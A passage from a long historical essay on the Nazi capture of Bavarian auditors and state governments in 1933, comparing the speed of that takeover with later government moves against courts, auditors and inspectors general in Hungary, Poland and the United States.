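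In 1939 the audit branch looked into the pay of Siebert and Wagner. Both received the same salary as Reich ministers, plus an allowance of 840 marks a year that Reich ministers did not get. The auditors considered the allowance illegal. The branch wrote to Siebert in May and had no answer by the following January. Müller wrote in November 1940 and got no answer either. When he raised the matter in person in March 1941, Siebert explained that Hitler had wanted the Bavarian ministers to earn as much as Reich ministers. The Reich finance minister had refused them a supplement of three per cent, so they had paid themselves the allowance. Siebert asked for two or three months to settle it. Müller agreed, and the matter does not appear in the files again.

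Even Hitler's spoken decisions had the force of law, and the auditors could not review them. Officials therefore learned to answer awkward questions by saying that Hitler had approved the expense. The auditors once asked the Reich chancellery whether a particular decision existed. The chancellery answered that Hitler might well have made it, and the auditors stopped asking.

Other inquiries ended in much the same way:

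| Whom the auditors examined | What they objected to | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Siebert | Public money for most of a 3,235-mark social evening for 372 officials in 1939 | Potsdam saw no need to pursue it |
| Wagner | 250 marks a month towards the upkeep of his official villa | The Reich finance minister had no objection, and in January 1942 Potsdam told Munich to drop the case |
| Wagner's theatre authority | Unclear payments to the director of Munich's state operetta | The authority withheld his contract for years |
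| Epp | High travel costs, including a trip to Göring's wedding | His office called the wedding an official duty, and the auditors let it rest |
| Bavarian Political Police | No receipts for 150,000 marks of intelligence spending in 1936 | The auditors recorded a breach in 1940 and went no further |

The operetta's director, Fritz Fischer, had powerful protection. *Finanzkontrolle in Bayern unterm Hakenkreuz 1933* (2012), a summary of Heydenreuter's study by today's Bavarian audit court, the Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof, reports that Wagner had hired him by oral agreement and that Hitler visited the theatre five times. Epp's office defended Epp's travel bills by saying that other governors travelled less because each governed an area that matched his own party region, whereas Epp had six regions to cover and was not a Gauleiter himself.

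### Dachau's accounts

The inquiry into the Dachau concentration camp began in 1936, before the staff grew. The SS had taken over guard duty from the Bavarian police in April 1933 and began running the camp at the end of May, but the state kept paying more than a million marks a year towards it. A finance ministry office that made the first check of certain central bodies' accounts treated Dachau as a routine case and objected to its poor bookkeeping for 1933.

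Himmler's office replied that giving details would endanger its work and that it had spent the money to the best of its knowledge and conscience. It later asked the auditors to refrain from "petty and superfluous objections". The finance ministry asked the audit court for an opinion, but the court could not decide whether the camp was a state institution, which had to account for its spending, or a private body that received a subsidy.

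In its last report, in February 1937, the Bavarian court stated prominently that it had been unable to check the accounts of Dachau and the political police, and it left both items open. The Munich branch closed the Dachau item in April 1940, after the finance ministry promised to get cabinet approval for the undocumented spending. The auditors never mentioned what the camp was for.

In the same year the auditors inspected a police ski hostel on the Oberjoch pass and found that its managers had failed to record profits properly and had bought a car with some of the money. The hostel and the camp both came under Himmler, but the auditors pursued the hostel far more thoroughly.

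### What the auditors achieved

Judged by the four powers of an overseer, the auditors were better placed than their results suggest. At first they had some independence in appointments. Nobody forced out Saemisch or Stenglein, and even Müller usually promoted people for their ability or because he knew them, with politics second. They could see the papers of most ordinary offices, but not those of the army or the party, and ministers could ignore their letters. They could report only inside the government, and from 1940 the printed reports on Bavaria went only to the ministries.

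Nobody had to act on what they found, and I would not expect more access to have made up for this.

In the salary case the auditors had the facts, and their president put the question to the minister in person, but nothing followed. The branch grew to 45 posts while its findings no longer had readers outside the government, so staff numbers are a poor guide to an overseer's strength, for AI evaluators as well as for auditors. At least until Müller's appointment, the branch was hollowed out more than captured, because its auditors kept asking awkward questions.

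They could be firmer with minor offices and building contractors. One regional farm office had spent 90 marks on a pewter plate as a birthday present for a senior Nazi leader, and it promised not to charge such gifts to its budget again. In November 1944 the branch inspected a road tunnel near Garmisch that building firms were converting into workshops for the Messerschmitt aircraft company. The firms had received 700,000 marks without a contract, and the auditors told the architect in charge to follow the pricing rules.

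Work of this kind helped the regime by keeping the ordinary administration honest and saving money for the war. According to Marktanner, the Reich court's task from 1940 was to find funds anywhere in the state that could go to the armed forces. Müller wanted the government to class the court as essential to the war effort so that it would survive.

After the war Friedrich Cammerer, a senior auditor who had never joined the party, told the American occupation authorities that some of his colleagues had opposed the regime. He said that one of them, Hans Zott, had uncovered tax evasion by Streicher in 1938 and made him pay. The records of that case are lost, and Cammerer badly needed experienced staff, so his account is weak evidence. Heydenreuter found no convincing sign of political criticism in the files, although he had picked out the politically sensitive ones. He describes the branch as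 a refuge for largely apolitical officials with a strict sense of duty.

That seems fair to the auditors' motives but too generous about their results. Siebert, Wagner and Epp faced little more than correspondence over the auditors' objections, and Müller warned his directors in October 1938 against pursuing small matters too stubbornly. At Dachau the auditors helped the regime when they closed the item in 1940, because the state's books then showed money that the SS had refused to account for as properly approved spending.

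## How long the takeover took and why it was fast

Bavaria's government fell 38 days after Hitler became chancellor. Other start and end dates for the takeover are just as defensible and give durations from nine days to more than a year.

| Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Reichstag Fire Decree, 28 February 1933 | Epp's appointment in Bavaria, 9 March 1933 | 9 |
| Hitler becomes chancellor, 30 January 1933 | Epp's appointment in Bavaria, 9 March 1933 | 38 |
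| Hitler becomes chancellor, 30 January 1933 | Reichstag passes the Enabling Act, 23 March 1933 | 52 |
| Hitler becomes chancellor, 30 January 1933 | Law on the Reich governors, 7 April 1933 | 67 |
| Papen removes the Prussian government, 20 July 1932 | Epp's appointment in Bavaria, 9 March 1933 | 232 |
| Hitler becomes chancellor, 30 January 1933 | Abolition of the Reichsrat, 14 February 1934 | 380 |

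These figures leave out the first day. Bavaria's takeover could also be dated to 16 March, when Epp took control of its whole government. That would add a week to each count that ends with Bavaria.

The nine-day count measures how quickly Frick's emergency power worked once he had it. The 38-day count leaves out work that others had already done for Hitler. Papen had taken Prussia, and the Nazi Party was running five smaller states by January, so only nine of the 17 state governments fell in March. Counting from Papen's coup includes Prussia but combines two plans with different aims, since Papen acted partly to keep the Nazis from governing Prussia. The 380-day count ends with the abolition of a chamber whose votes Hitler's governors had controlled for months.

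### How historians have dated the takeover

Wells, one of the earliest scholars to write about the takeover, judged that by November 1935 it had lasted almost three years and was still not quite finished. In *Reichsreform and Prussian Verwaltungsreform in 1932*, Wells (1933) had recalled a description, then some forty years old, of the German Empire as a pact among a lion (Prussia), six foxes and twenty mice. The 1919 constitution had not settled whether Germany should become a single state or stay a federation, and in 1936 Wells wrote that the Nazis had. He treated the unification of German law and the redrawing of state borders as parts of the same process.

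That account works as a history of German federalism but less well as a history of the dictatorship, because it makes the coordination laws look like the last stage of a reform that Germans had discussed for decades. Erzberger, one of the reformers, had wanted a single state, but under an elected Reichstag.

Other writers asked why the republic had failed at all, and many early answers blamed German tradition. According to Beck and Jones in *From Weimar to Hitler*, the British historian Robert Thomson Clark disagreed as early as 1935. He argued that Hitler's appointment was the end of a chain of events and would not have happened if any one of them had gone differently.

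The West German political scientist Karl Dietrich Bracher placed the start earlier, in 1930. His *Die Auflösung der Weimarer Republik* (1955) divided the Weimar Republic's collapse into a loss of power under Brüning, a power vacuum under Papen and Schleicher, and the Nazi seizure of power. In this account, Hitler's own part took a few weeks at the end of a process that had lasted almost three years.

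Morsey traces rule by decree back further, to 1919–1923, when he counts 136 emergency decrees and six enabling acts. He thinks these had already accustomed Germans to a sidelined Reichstag. But he also counts 20 emergency decrees between 30 January and 23 March 1933. Hindenburg had issued 60 in the whole of 1932, so the rate more than doubled under Hitler.

Historians who agree that parliamentary government ended in 1930 disagree about who was responsible. Karl Dietrich Erdmann, quoted in *Das Ende der Weimarer Republik 1929–1933*, held that the parliamentary system destroyed itself when the parties at either end of the last broad coalition could no longer compromise, and that nobody had brought it down from outside. Benjamin Carter Hett blames the conservatives around Hindenburg. In *The Death of Democracy* (2018), as quoted in The New York Review of Books, he writes that the deadlock of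 1932 "was manufactured by a political right wing" that wanted to shut out more than half the population.

In the 1960s Hans Mommsen and Martin Broszat drew attention to how little the Nazis had planned. Mommsen saw Hitler's hasty response to the Reichstag fire as typical of how the regime behaved. Broszat's *Der Staat Hitlers* described a party revolution from below alongside the Enabling Act. Broszat thought the coordination of the states started a new conflict between the centre and the regions, while Wells thought it ended an old one. On Broszat and Mommsen's approach it is hard to say when the takeover ended, because the governors and the Berlin ministries were still fighting over the states' powers during the war.

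More recent books have shortened the period again. Peter Fritzsche's *Hitler's First Hundred Days* ends in May 1933. Uwe Wittstock's *February 1933* covers a single month, and Hitler already headed a dictatorship by the end of it, according to History Today's *February 1933 by Uwe Wittstock review*. Zerback's *Triumph der Gewalt* is an exception, running from 1932 to Hindenburg's death in August 1934. Zerback points out that many Germans did not experience 30 January 1933 as a deep break, because Hitler's cabinet looked like one more in a line of short-lived ones.

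Most historians of the Third Reich think the night of the Reichstag fire mattered more than the passing of the Enabling Act, according to Stibbe's (2024) review, *Ein Tag im März. Das Ermächtigungsgesetz und der Untergang der Weimarer Republik*. The review also gives the case for the later date, that the act let the regime keep up an illusion of legal continuity. For the states, the earlier date clearly mattered more, because all nine of the March takeovers began before the Reichstag voted on the Enabling Act, and Frick relied on the Fire Decree to send commissioners south.

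### Ryback's *53 Days* and its reviewers

The best-known recent count is in the title of Timothy Ryback's *53 Days* (2026). Ryback, a historian who directs the Institute for Historical Justice and Reconciliation in The Hague, counts from Hitler's appointment to the Enabling Act, which is 52 days, or 53 if both the first and last days are included. In an essay for The Atlantic, quoted by the blog Progress Pond, he gave a more exact figure of one month, three weeks, two days, eight hours and 40 minutes.

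Ryback argues that Hitler used the republic's own constitution to destroy it. In September 1930 Hitler had told Germany's highest court that he would pursue his aims only by constitutional means. According to Shelf Awareness' *53 Days* (2026), Ryback describes Hitler first attacking the press, then purging the Prussian administration and cutting back the states' rights, and then exploiting the Reichstag fire. That order is right for Prussia, but the governments in Munich, Stuttgart and Karlsruhe fell after the fire, through the decree that followed it.

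Reviewers mostly accept the period and the pace. Hett (2026), in *Hitler's 'Flood the Zone' Strategy*, writes that the speed and violence shocked everyone, since political experts had thought the conservatives controlled Hitler. Air Mail's *53 Days* also dates the end of the republic to 23 March. Jacob Heilbrunn, in Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *How Hitler Created A Dictatorship in 53 Days* (2026), adds that Hitler was far from secure in his first month. In early February, 200,000 Social Democrats gathered in Berlin to defend the republic, about ten times the number of storm troopers who had marched there on 30 January.

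Their objections are mainly about what the book leaves out. The New York Times reviewer, in an extract on the review site Book Marks, suspected Ryback of choosing details for their resemblance to Donald Trump's presidency, and objected that the book doesn't discuss how the two periods differ. Ryback rarely makes the comparison openly in the book, but he does in Literary Hub's *March 5, 1933* (2026), where he compares the 33 per cent that Hitler "was polling" with Trump's approval rating. The two figures measure different things, since the 33 per cent was the Nazis' share of the vote against many other parties in November 1932, while an approval rating measures opinion of one person.

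*The Swastika and the Red Hat* (Irmscher, 2026), a review in the Washington Monthly, praises Ryback's week-by-week account but finds errors about people the Nazis killed. According to the review, the journalist Leo Krell died in hospital after SA men tortured him, and the man they threw from a window was Siegfried Kindermann, a baker's apprentice. Ryback also gives the wrong surname for Max Neumann, a murdered merchant. These mistakes do not affect the chronology.

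A more serious problem for the argument is the phrase "constitutional means". Heilbrunn accepts it and says that Hitler obtained power rather than seizing it. The Historisches Lexikon Bayerns says that the process broke the constitution, and that the Nazis preferred the word *Machtübernahme*, "assumption of power", because it made the change sound legitimate. The encyclopedia is right about the states. Epp had no legal basis for making himself acting minister-president, and by the State Court's reasoning of 1932 Papen could not instruct Prussia's delegates in the Reichsrat. Hitler and his ministers used legal forms wherever they could and broke the rules when those were not enough.

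Ryback also calls the republic's end a suicide, partly because, according to Publishers Weekly's summary, the courts and state governments resisted weakly. That criticism is fair to the judges of 1932 but less fair to Held and Bolz, who protested to Berlin and refused to resign.

### Testing the explanations against the states

The Historisches Lexikon Bayerns notes that nobody has yet thoroughly compared the takeovers of the individual states. Any ranking of causes is therefore provisional, but the states differed enough to test some of the usual explanations.

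Caretaker cabinets explain less of the takeover's speed than one might expect. Bavaria, Württemberg, Saxony, Hesse and Hamburg all had one, and all five fell. Baden's government had a parliamentary majority, but Robert Wagner controlled all of it three days after Frick appointed him commissioner, while the same step took a week in neighbouring Württemberg and Bavaria. The delay in Württemberg came partly from a Nazi quarrel over who should lead the state. In Bavaria, Held's refusal to resign gained his cabinet about four days compared with Baden's. Lacking a majority did more harm to Braun's Prussian cabinet in July 1932.

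The Prussian precedent is not enough to explain the speed either. Hitler could have asked Hindenburg for a similar decree against Bavaria on his first day in office, but he left the southern states alone for more than five weeks. On 2 February he told the Reichsrat that he did not intend to intrude on the states' sovereignty, according to Ryback's Atlantic essay *Hitler Used a Bogus Crisis of 'Public Order' to Make Himself Dictator*.

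After the Fire Decree of 28 February, Hindenburg no longer had to sign a separate order against each state, and Frick could act by telegram. Within two days of the cabinet's decision on 7 March, he had acted against all four states it named. The decree, rather than domestic politics, explains why governments as different as Baden's and Bavaria's fell in the same week.

SA violence was part of nearly every takeover, but it had failed before. In November 1923 Hitler tried to seize power in Munich with armed followers, and police and soldiers loyal to the government stopped them with a short burst of gunfire. When the SA took to the streets of Munich again in March 1933, Held did not let the police shoot. By then Hitler was chancellor, and firing on the SA would have given Frick his proof of disorder. The SA's crowds were effective in 1933 because those who could have stopped them had either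 joined them or feared the consequences of trying.

In every major confrontation of the period, the side that the army supported or left alone won. In October 1923 troops enforced the removal of Saxony's government, and a few weeks later soldiers helped to defeat Hitler in Munich. In July 1932 they arrested Berlin's police chiefs for Papen. In March 1933 Blomberg kept them in barracks, and no state government survived. The army's neutrality helps to explain why, but it was the same in every state, so it cannot explain why Baden fell faster than Bavaria.

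The new commissioners took over the police first and the ministries afterwards. In Prussia the Nazis could start earlier because Papen had already put the police under the Reich. They dismissed 24 of Prussia's 35 police commissioners, according to Heilbrunn, and on 22 February Göring enrolled about 50,000 men from the SA, the SS and the Stahlhelm as auxiliaries. Hitler therefore controlled the police for about three fifths of Germany's people before the Reichstag burned, as the southern ministers knew.

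### Self-alignment

Many officials, associations and parties conformed before anyone ordered them to. German historians call this *Selbstgleichschaltung*, or self-alignment. Ziemann and Rossol (2023) list it with emergency law and violence in the title of *Ausnahmerecht, gewalt und selbstgleichschaltung. Die machtergreifung der NSDAP 1933*. They think the Nazis followed no blueprint and used whatever openings they found or made.

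Well before the recent books, Bracher, Wolfgang Sauer and Gerhard Schulz called the capitulation of 1933 a social and intellectual event as well as a political one in *Die nationalsozialistische Machtergreifung* (1960). They accepted that opportunism and fear had played a part, but thought that neither could explain why so many people, especially the educated, came to identify with the regime.

Fritzsche links consent to violence. The coalition won only 52 per cent of the vote on 5 March, yet within two months most of the other 48 per cent seemed to have vanished. He argues that the public humiliation of opponents silenced them and made accomplices of the people who watched and enjoyed it. Contemporaries mocked those who rushed to join the party after the election as "March casualties". Hillenbrand stresses force instead, calling coordination "overwhelmingly coercive" and suggesting "complete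 Nazification" as a plainer name for it.

Most of this came too late to explain the fall of the state governments. The rush into the party followed the election of 5 March, and the trade unions and sports clubs conformed or disappeared over the following months. The important exception is Baden's police, who had been free to join the party since 22 February. Two weeks later, Schmitt could not rely on them to defend his ministry.

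Self-alignment better explains why nothing the Nazis did in March was reversed. On 28 and 29 April the Bavarian parliament held its last session and passed an enabling act for the state cabinet. The Nazis and German Nationalists held 56 seats, the Bavarian People's Party 30 and the Social Democrats 17. Only the Social Democrats voted against the act. A Reich law of 31 March had already allowed the cabinet to legislate without parliament, so the Bavarian People's Party was giving up a power that parliament had largely lost four weeks earlier. The SA's presence in the streets no doubt affected its vote. The act still gave Siebert's cabinet the formal approval of the party it had replaced.

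### Did Bavaria fall from within?

Historians have argued most persistently about the causes of the takeover in Bavaria. Karl Schwend's *Bayern zwischen Monarchie und Diktatur* (1954) argues that pressure from Berlin overwhelmed the state. Falk Wiesemann's study of the prehistory of the takeover (1975) argues instead that Bavaria collapsed through its own weakness and a leaning towards fascism. The Historisches Lexikon Bayerns considers the question still open.

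A good deal of evidence supports Wiesemann's position, including the failure to form a coalition with the Social Democrats in 1932 and the offer Held's cabinet made to the Nazis in March 1933. No Bavarian official organised any resistance on 9 March.

Schwend's side can cite the election of 5 March, when the Nazis won 43.1 per cent in Bavaria, slightly less than in Germany as a whole. The encyclopedia concludes that the takeover went against the will of a considerable majority. Held also refused to appoint Epp, so Frick had to order the appointment.

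Baden is the best available test of whether a majority would have saved Bavaria's government. Baden's government had one, and Frick's commissioner still removed it in three days. A coalition of Catholics and Social Democrats in Munich would therefore probably have fallen in March too, so outside pressure better explains the timing. Wiesemann's argument is stronger for the months before and after. A Bavarian government with a secure majority might have gone to the State Court in February with more authority, and a party less willing to accommodate the Nazis might not have voted for their enabling act in April.

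### What holds whichever dates are used

In every version of the chronology, the remedies took longer than the takeover. The State Court needed 97 days to rule on Papen's coup. At that pace, a complaint filed on the day Hitler became chancellor would have led to a ruling in May 1933, a month after the law on the Reich governors. The court's refusal of an interim order in July 1932, five days after the coup, mattered more in practice than its judgment in October.

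The legal changes also came last. After seizing Bavaria, Hitler's government took 29 days to place governors over the states and 342 days to abolish the Reichsrat. Anyone who waited for a law abolishing an institution before raising the alarm would have been about a year late, when no independent state government remained to warn.

Each state government also had very little time once the Reich moved against it. Papen took over Prussia in one day, and the southern cabinets lost their police within a day or so of Frick's order. This holds under both Bracher's dating and Ryback's, because the years of presidential rule weakened the Reichstag but left the Bavarian and Baden governments in control of their own police until the week they fell.

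Germany was no longer a working democracy when Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, so the 53-day count from that date doesn't measure how long it took to overturn one. The Reichstag had met on only 13 days in the previous year, and the Reich government he took over already controlled Prussia.

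## How elected governments have captured courts and auditors since 2010

Bavaria's government fell nine days after the Reichstag Fire Decree, but that case is too extreme to show how quickly such takeovers typically happen. Since 2010, elected governments in Hungary, Poland and the United States have gained control over courts, auditors and internal watchdogs through legislative votes, appointments and dismissals, without a party army. Opposition parties kept their seats, and officials who lost their posts could sue.

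According to Castillo-Ortiz's *The Illiberal Abuse of Constitutional Courts in Europe*, which covers Hungary, Poland and Turkey, governments that attack a constitutional court usually want leverage over the judges and limits on what the judges may review. A government that has both can use the court to get around the constitution.

### Hungary from 2010

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its Christian Democratic allies won 53 per cent of the vote in April 2010, which gave them two thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to change any part of the constitution. Gadó, Kerekes and Magyar point out in *From the Rule of Law to the Law of Rule* (2024) that voters did not elect the president directly, so no one with a separate mandate stood in the way.

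Hungary's Constitutional Court could strike down any law that conflicted with the constitution. According to The Orange Files' *The Constitutional Court*, one of the new Fidesz government's first acts was to change the parliamentary committee that nominates the court's judges. Each party in parliament had previously held one seat, so a government needed some opposition support for its candidates. The change gave parties seats in proportion to their size, which let Fidesz nominate and elect judges alone.

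On 26 October 2010 the judges then unanimously struck down a 98 per cent tax on large severance payments to public employees, which Parliament had backdated to 2005. The government had presented the tax as a measure against overpaid former officials, but it also hit teachers and doctors with decades of service, as Halmai (2018) notes. On the day of the ruling, the government proposed constitutional amendments to allow some retroactive laws and stop the court from reviewing most tax and budget laws.

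On 4 November 2010 five civil society groups asked the Council of Europe for an opinion from the Venice Commission, its advisory body on constitutional law (text in Hungarian Civil Liberties Union's *Five NGOs’ Joint Letter to the Venice Commission* (2010)). Hungary's parliament voted 12 days later. OSW's *Hungary* (2010), an analysis from a Warsaw research centre, reports that 261 of 386 members voted for the restriction and that parliament immediately reinstated the tax. The commission condemned the restriction in 2011, after it had taken effect.

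As long as the state's debt exceeded half of GDP, the judges could annul a budget law only if it violated one of a few listed rights, such as the right to life or freedom of religion. Kelemen, a legal scholar, notes that the list left out the right to property, which a 98 per cent tax is most likely to violate.

Hungary's parliament amended the old constitution 12 times between May 2010 and November 2011. According to Gadó and colleagues' book, an amendment took 16 days on average from proposal to final vote, and the fastest took six. One amendment enlarged the Constitutional Court to 15 judges, and Fidesz quickly filled the new seats. On 14 March 2011 the governing parties presented a new constitution, whose drafters remain unknown, and parliament adopted it 35 days later.

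Judges elected under the new rules did not hold a majority on Hungary's Constitutional Court until 2013. For almost three years, the court could still rule against the government but could no longer protect its rulings, because the government responded to defeats by changing the constitution. In 2013 the government wrote into the constitution several provisions that the judges had annulled. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, cited this practice as evidence that Hungary's checks and balances were eroding.

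Fidesz took over the media regulator and the state auditor more simply. In the summer of 2010 parliament elected László Domokos, a Fidesz member of parliament, to head the State Audit Office for 12 years. That autumn it filled all five seats on the new Media Council with Fidesz nominees for nine years, so both sets of appointments would outlast two parliaments. Bánkuti, Halmai and Scheppele argued in *Hungary’s Illiberal Turn* (2012) that Fidesz had given itself as much freedom as possible while entrenching its power, policies and people against later governments.

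In December 2017, four months before an election, Domokos's office penalised the opposition party Jobbik for accepting billboard space below the market price. Hungarian law did not allow Jobbik to challenge the findings in court. Nazi leaders could ignore the Munich auditors, but the Hungarian government had good reason to keep its audit office strong, because the office could hurt the government's rivals.

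### Poland from 2015

Law and Justice, a nationalist conservative party, won a majority in Poland's parliament in October 2015 but fell far short of the two thirds needed to amend the constitution. It therefore tried to control the Constitutional Tribunal through the tribunal's judges.

The outgoing parliament had given Law and Justice an excuse by electing five judges in October, two of them to seats that would not become vacant until December. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the party, refused to swear in any of the five. The new parliament declared their election void on 25 November and elected five others on 2 December, and Duda swore in four of them that night. The next day the Tribunal ruled that the old parliament had filled three of the seats lawfully and two unlawfully.

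The Tribunal's president, Andrzej Rzepliński, would not let the three judges elected to occupied seats hear cases. Parliament responded in late December 2015 with a law that required 13 of the 15 judges to take part in most rulings and forced the Tribunal to hear cases in the order they arrived. The judges struck this law down on 9 March 2016. The constitution required the government to print the ruling in the official journal, but the government refused and ignored it. Rzepliński's term ended that December. On 21 December, 392 days after the vote of 25 November 2015, Duda appointed Julia Przyłębska, a judge elected the previous year, as president, and she admitted the three disputed judges.

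In August 2019 the Law and Justice majority chose its own finance minister, Marian Banaś, for a six-year term as president of Poland's supreme audit office, which reports to parliament. Weeks later journalists reported that a building he owned in Kraków had housed a hotel that rented rooms by the hour. The party pressed him to resign, but he refused. The constitution protected his independence, and parliament could dismiss him only on a few grounds, such as a criminal conviction.

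Banaś then became one of the government's most troublesome critics. In May 2021 his auditors reported that Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki had no legal basis for ordering preparations for a postal presidential election in 2020. The election never took place in that form, but the preparations had cost tens of millions of złoty. The auditors referred the matter to prosecutors, whose chief, Zbigniew Ziobro, was also the justice minister. The prosecutors charged no minister, but they asked parliament to lift Banaś's immunity so that they could charge him.

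His motives are open to suspicion, since he was in trouble with Law and Justice before his office investigated the party. But the case shows why secure tenure matters more than who makes the appointment. The party picked a loyal man and could not control him once their interests diverged. He had the access and freedom to report, but the person who should have acted on his findings belonged to the government they concerned.

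### The dismissal of the US inspectors general

An inspector general is an official inside a US government agency who audits its spending, investigates misconduct and reports to both Congress and the agency's head. On 24 January 2025, four days after Donald Trump returned to the presidency, the White House dismissed more than a dozen of them in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". The agencies then cut off the inspectors' access to buildings and networks, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

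CBPP, a Washington think tank, counts 15 of the 25 Senate-confirmed inspectors general as fired in Trump's purge. The advocacy group Public Citizen counts 17 dismissals in the purge and 21 by 2026. The later dismissals include Paul Martin, inspector general of the US foreign aid agency, whom Trump fired a day after Martin's office published warnings about the effects of dismantling the agency.

The law allowed the president to dismiss inspectors general if he gave Congress 30 days' notice. After Trump removed several in his first term, Congress added a requirement in 2022 that the notice include detailed reasons for each dismissal, according to Law & Crime. When Trump dismissed inspectors general in January 2025, he gave neither notice nor reasons.

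Eight of the dismissed officials sued on 12 February. The Justice Department answered that the law let the president remove inspectors general "at any time and with no preconditions". It argued that the notice requirement did not limit this power because it stood in a separate sentence, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*. This reading is weak because it leaves the notice requirement with almost no purpose.

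Judge Ana Reyes agreed with the plaintiffs that Trump had obviously broken the law, but on 24 September 2025 she refused to reinstate them. She reasoned that Trump could give notice and remove them again after 30 days, so they had not suffered the irreparable harm needed to justify such an order. She put off deciding whether they could claim other remedies, such as back pay, until the Supreme Court had ruled on the president's removal power. In July 2026 the case was still pending, and none of the eight had returned to office.

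Her ruling came 243 days after the dismissals, about two and a half times as long as Germany's State Court took to rule on Papen's coup in Prussia.

The offices survived, but some of their other powers weakened. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security delayed or refused its inspector general's requests for information more than 20 times in six months, sometimes citing "management preference", according to *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, an investigation by the Washington news outlet NOTUS. At the Education Department, the acting inspector general, René Rocque, complained to the secretary in May 2025 about "unreasonable denials and delays" and lost the post soon afterwards.

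Cheryl Mason, a former adviser to Veterans Affairs Secretary Doug Collins, became his department's inspector general. After Collins's office complained that public alerts about urgent problems distracted senior staff, she stopped issuing them. She also cut passages on the loss of primary care doctors from a report, and her staff no longer brief Congress before publishing reports. Mason told NOTUS that her office was still independent, that she alone made the final decisions and that its work was "not about 'gotcha' with the department". A White House spokesperson said that Trump was restoring integrity and transparency and that his nominees were highly qualified.

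The output of these offices has also fallen. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) found that in the first half of fiscal year 2026 the watchdogs of the Cabinet departments issued 15 per cent fewer audit reports and 25 per cent fewer investigative reports than their averages for 2020 to 2024. By the end of May 2026 their staffs were 19 per cent smaller on average than in December 2024.

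| Department | Staff since December 2024 | Investigative reports against the 2020–2024 average |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | −31% | −55% |
| Education | −28% | −54% |
| Housing and Urban Development | −25% | −59% |

These figures count reports and don't measure whether the remaining ones are better or worse. A record 43-day government shutdown fell in the same half-year, but it affected all the departments, and the three offices that lost the most staff also had the steepest falls in investigations. Trump's budget for 2027 proposes cutting these offices' funding by a further 12 per cent on average, according to Piper in *Weakening the watchdogs*, although Congress has mostly refused such cuts. His budget office also withheld the 2026 funds of the council that trains inspectors general and hosts many of their websites, according to *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*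 by CREW, a group that campaigns on government ethics.

### Trump v. Slaughter

The inspectors general had little protection from dismissal, but the heads of many regulatory agencies had more. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law and began investigating AI companies in 2026, has five members who serve seven-year terms. By law the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired its two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities.

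Slaughter sued, and a district court ordered her reinstatement. It relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision in which the Supreme Court had upheld this protection for the same commission. The appeals court left the order in force, but in September 2025 the Supreme Court suspended the order until it could decide the case. The justices had already suspended a lower court's order restoring Gwynne Wilcox to the National Labor Relations Board, so neither woman kept her seat.

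The administration argued that the constitution gives "the executive Power" to one person, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the president. On 29 June 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC does executive work when it makes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies under some 80 statutes. He reasoned that voters can hold a president responsible for this work only if the president can dismiss the people doing it. He added that commissioners shielded from the president tend to become more dependent on Congress. The majority overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision.

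Slaughter's side argued that Congress had relied on that decision for 90 years when creating agencies and should be free to set reasonable conditions for dismissal. Roberts replied that the same reasoning would let Congress put most of the Justice Department beyond the president's control. The three dissenting justices, led by Sonia Sotomayor, pointed out that the constitution never mentions the removal of officials and that early American leaders disagreed about it.

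The dissenters' strongest point concerned the Federal Reserve, the central bank. On the same day, the justices upheld job protection for its governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". Sotomayor asked why only the officials who set monetary policy should escape a rule that supposedly follows from the constitution's structure. The majority answered that the bank resembles the first national banks. That may be a historical reason to treat it differently, but it does not explain why voters need less control over it.

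The ruling will probably affect dozens of agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Judge Florence Pan, dissenting in a related appeals court case, had put the number at about 33, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* reports. Congress can still require a minimum number of members for a decision or take powers away from an agency. But as Justice Neil Gorsuch noted, a president would probably veto a law that reduced the presidency's new authority.

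The limits of the new rule are still in dispute. In October 2026 a judge found that the Justice Department had unlawfully fired Maurene Comey, a career prosecutor (CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*).

Presidential control of the FTC differs from the capture of a watchdog because the commission mainly checks private companies, not the president. It does mean that a company under investigation has to win over one person instead of five. Inspectors general examine the president's own administration, so the argument that presidential control makes officials accountable to voters is much weaker for them. If the president can choose who investigates his administration, voters learn less about what he is responsible for.

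### How fast each power went

| Body | First step | Independent appointment | Access or jurisdiction | Freedom to report | Someone obliged to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary's Constitutional Court | Mid-2010 | Nominations mid-2010; majority of judges 2013 | Most budget laws, November 2010 | Kept | Weakened from November 2010 |
| Poland's Constitutional Tribunal | November 2015 | Disputed December 2015; lost December 2016 | Restricted by law, December 2015 | Kept until December 2016 | Lost March 2016 |
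| Poland's supreme audit office | August 2019 | Party's choice, but with secure tenure | Mostly kept | Kept | Absent until December 2023 |
| US inspectors general | January 2025 | Lost at most Cabinet departments, January 2025 | Refusals in some departments, 2025 | Weaker in some offices from 2025 | Formal duty remains |

Capturing the courts took about one year in Poland and three in Hungary, although the first damage came within weeks or months. The US dismissals took a day. Hungary's government had to create new seats or wait for judges' terms to end, and Poland's had to wait for Rzepliński to retire. The US president only had to send an email and ignore a notice requirement. Much of the difference comes from how well the law protected the people in office.

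Both courts lost the power to have their rulings obeyed before the government controlled a majority of their judges. The first ruling that a government reversed or refused to publish was therefore an earlier warning sign than the appointments.

Cross-national data give a rougher picture of how quickly democracies decline. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg asks several thousand experts to rate each country's institutions year by year. It corrects statistically for experts who rate more harshly than others and converts the ratings to scores from 0 to 1. Its researchers usually count a decline as an episode of autocratisation once a country's score for electoral democracy has dropped by at least 0.1. V-Dem's Anna Lührmann and Staffan Lindberg concluded in 2019 that recent declines in democracies had mostly been gradual and had kept up a legal façade.

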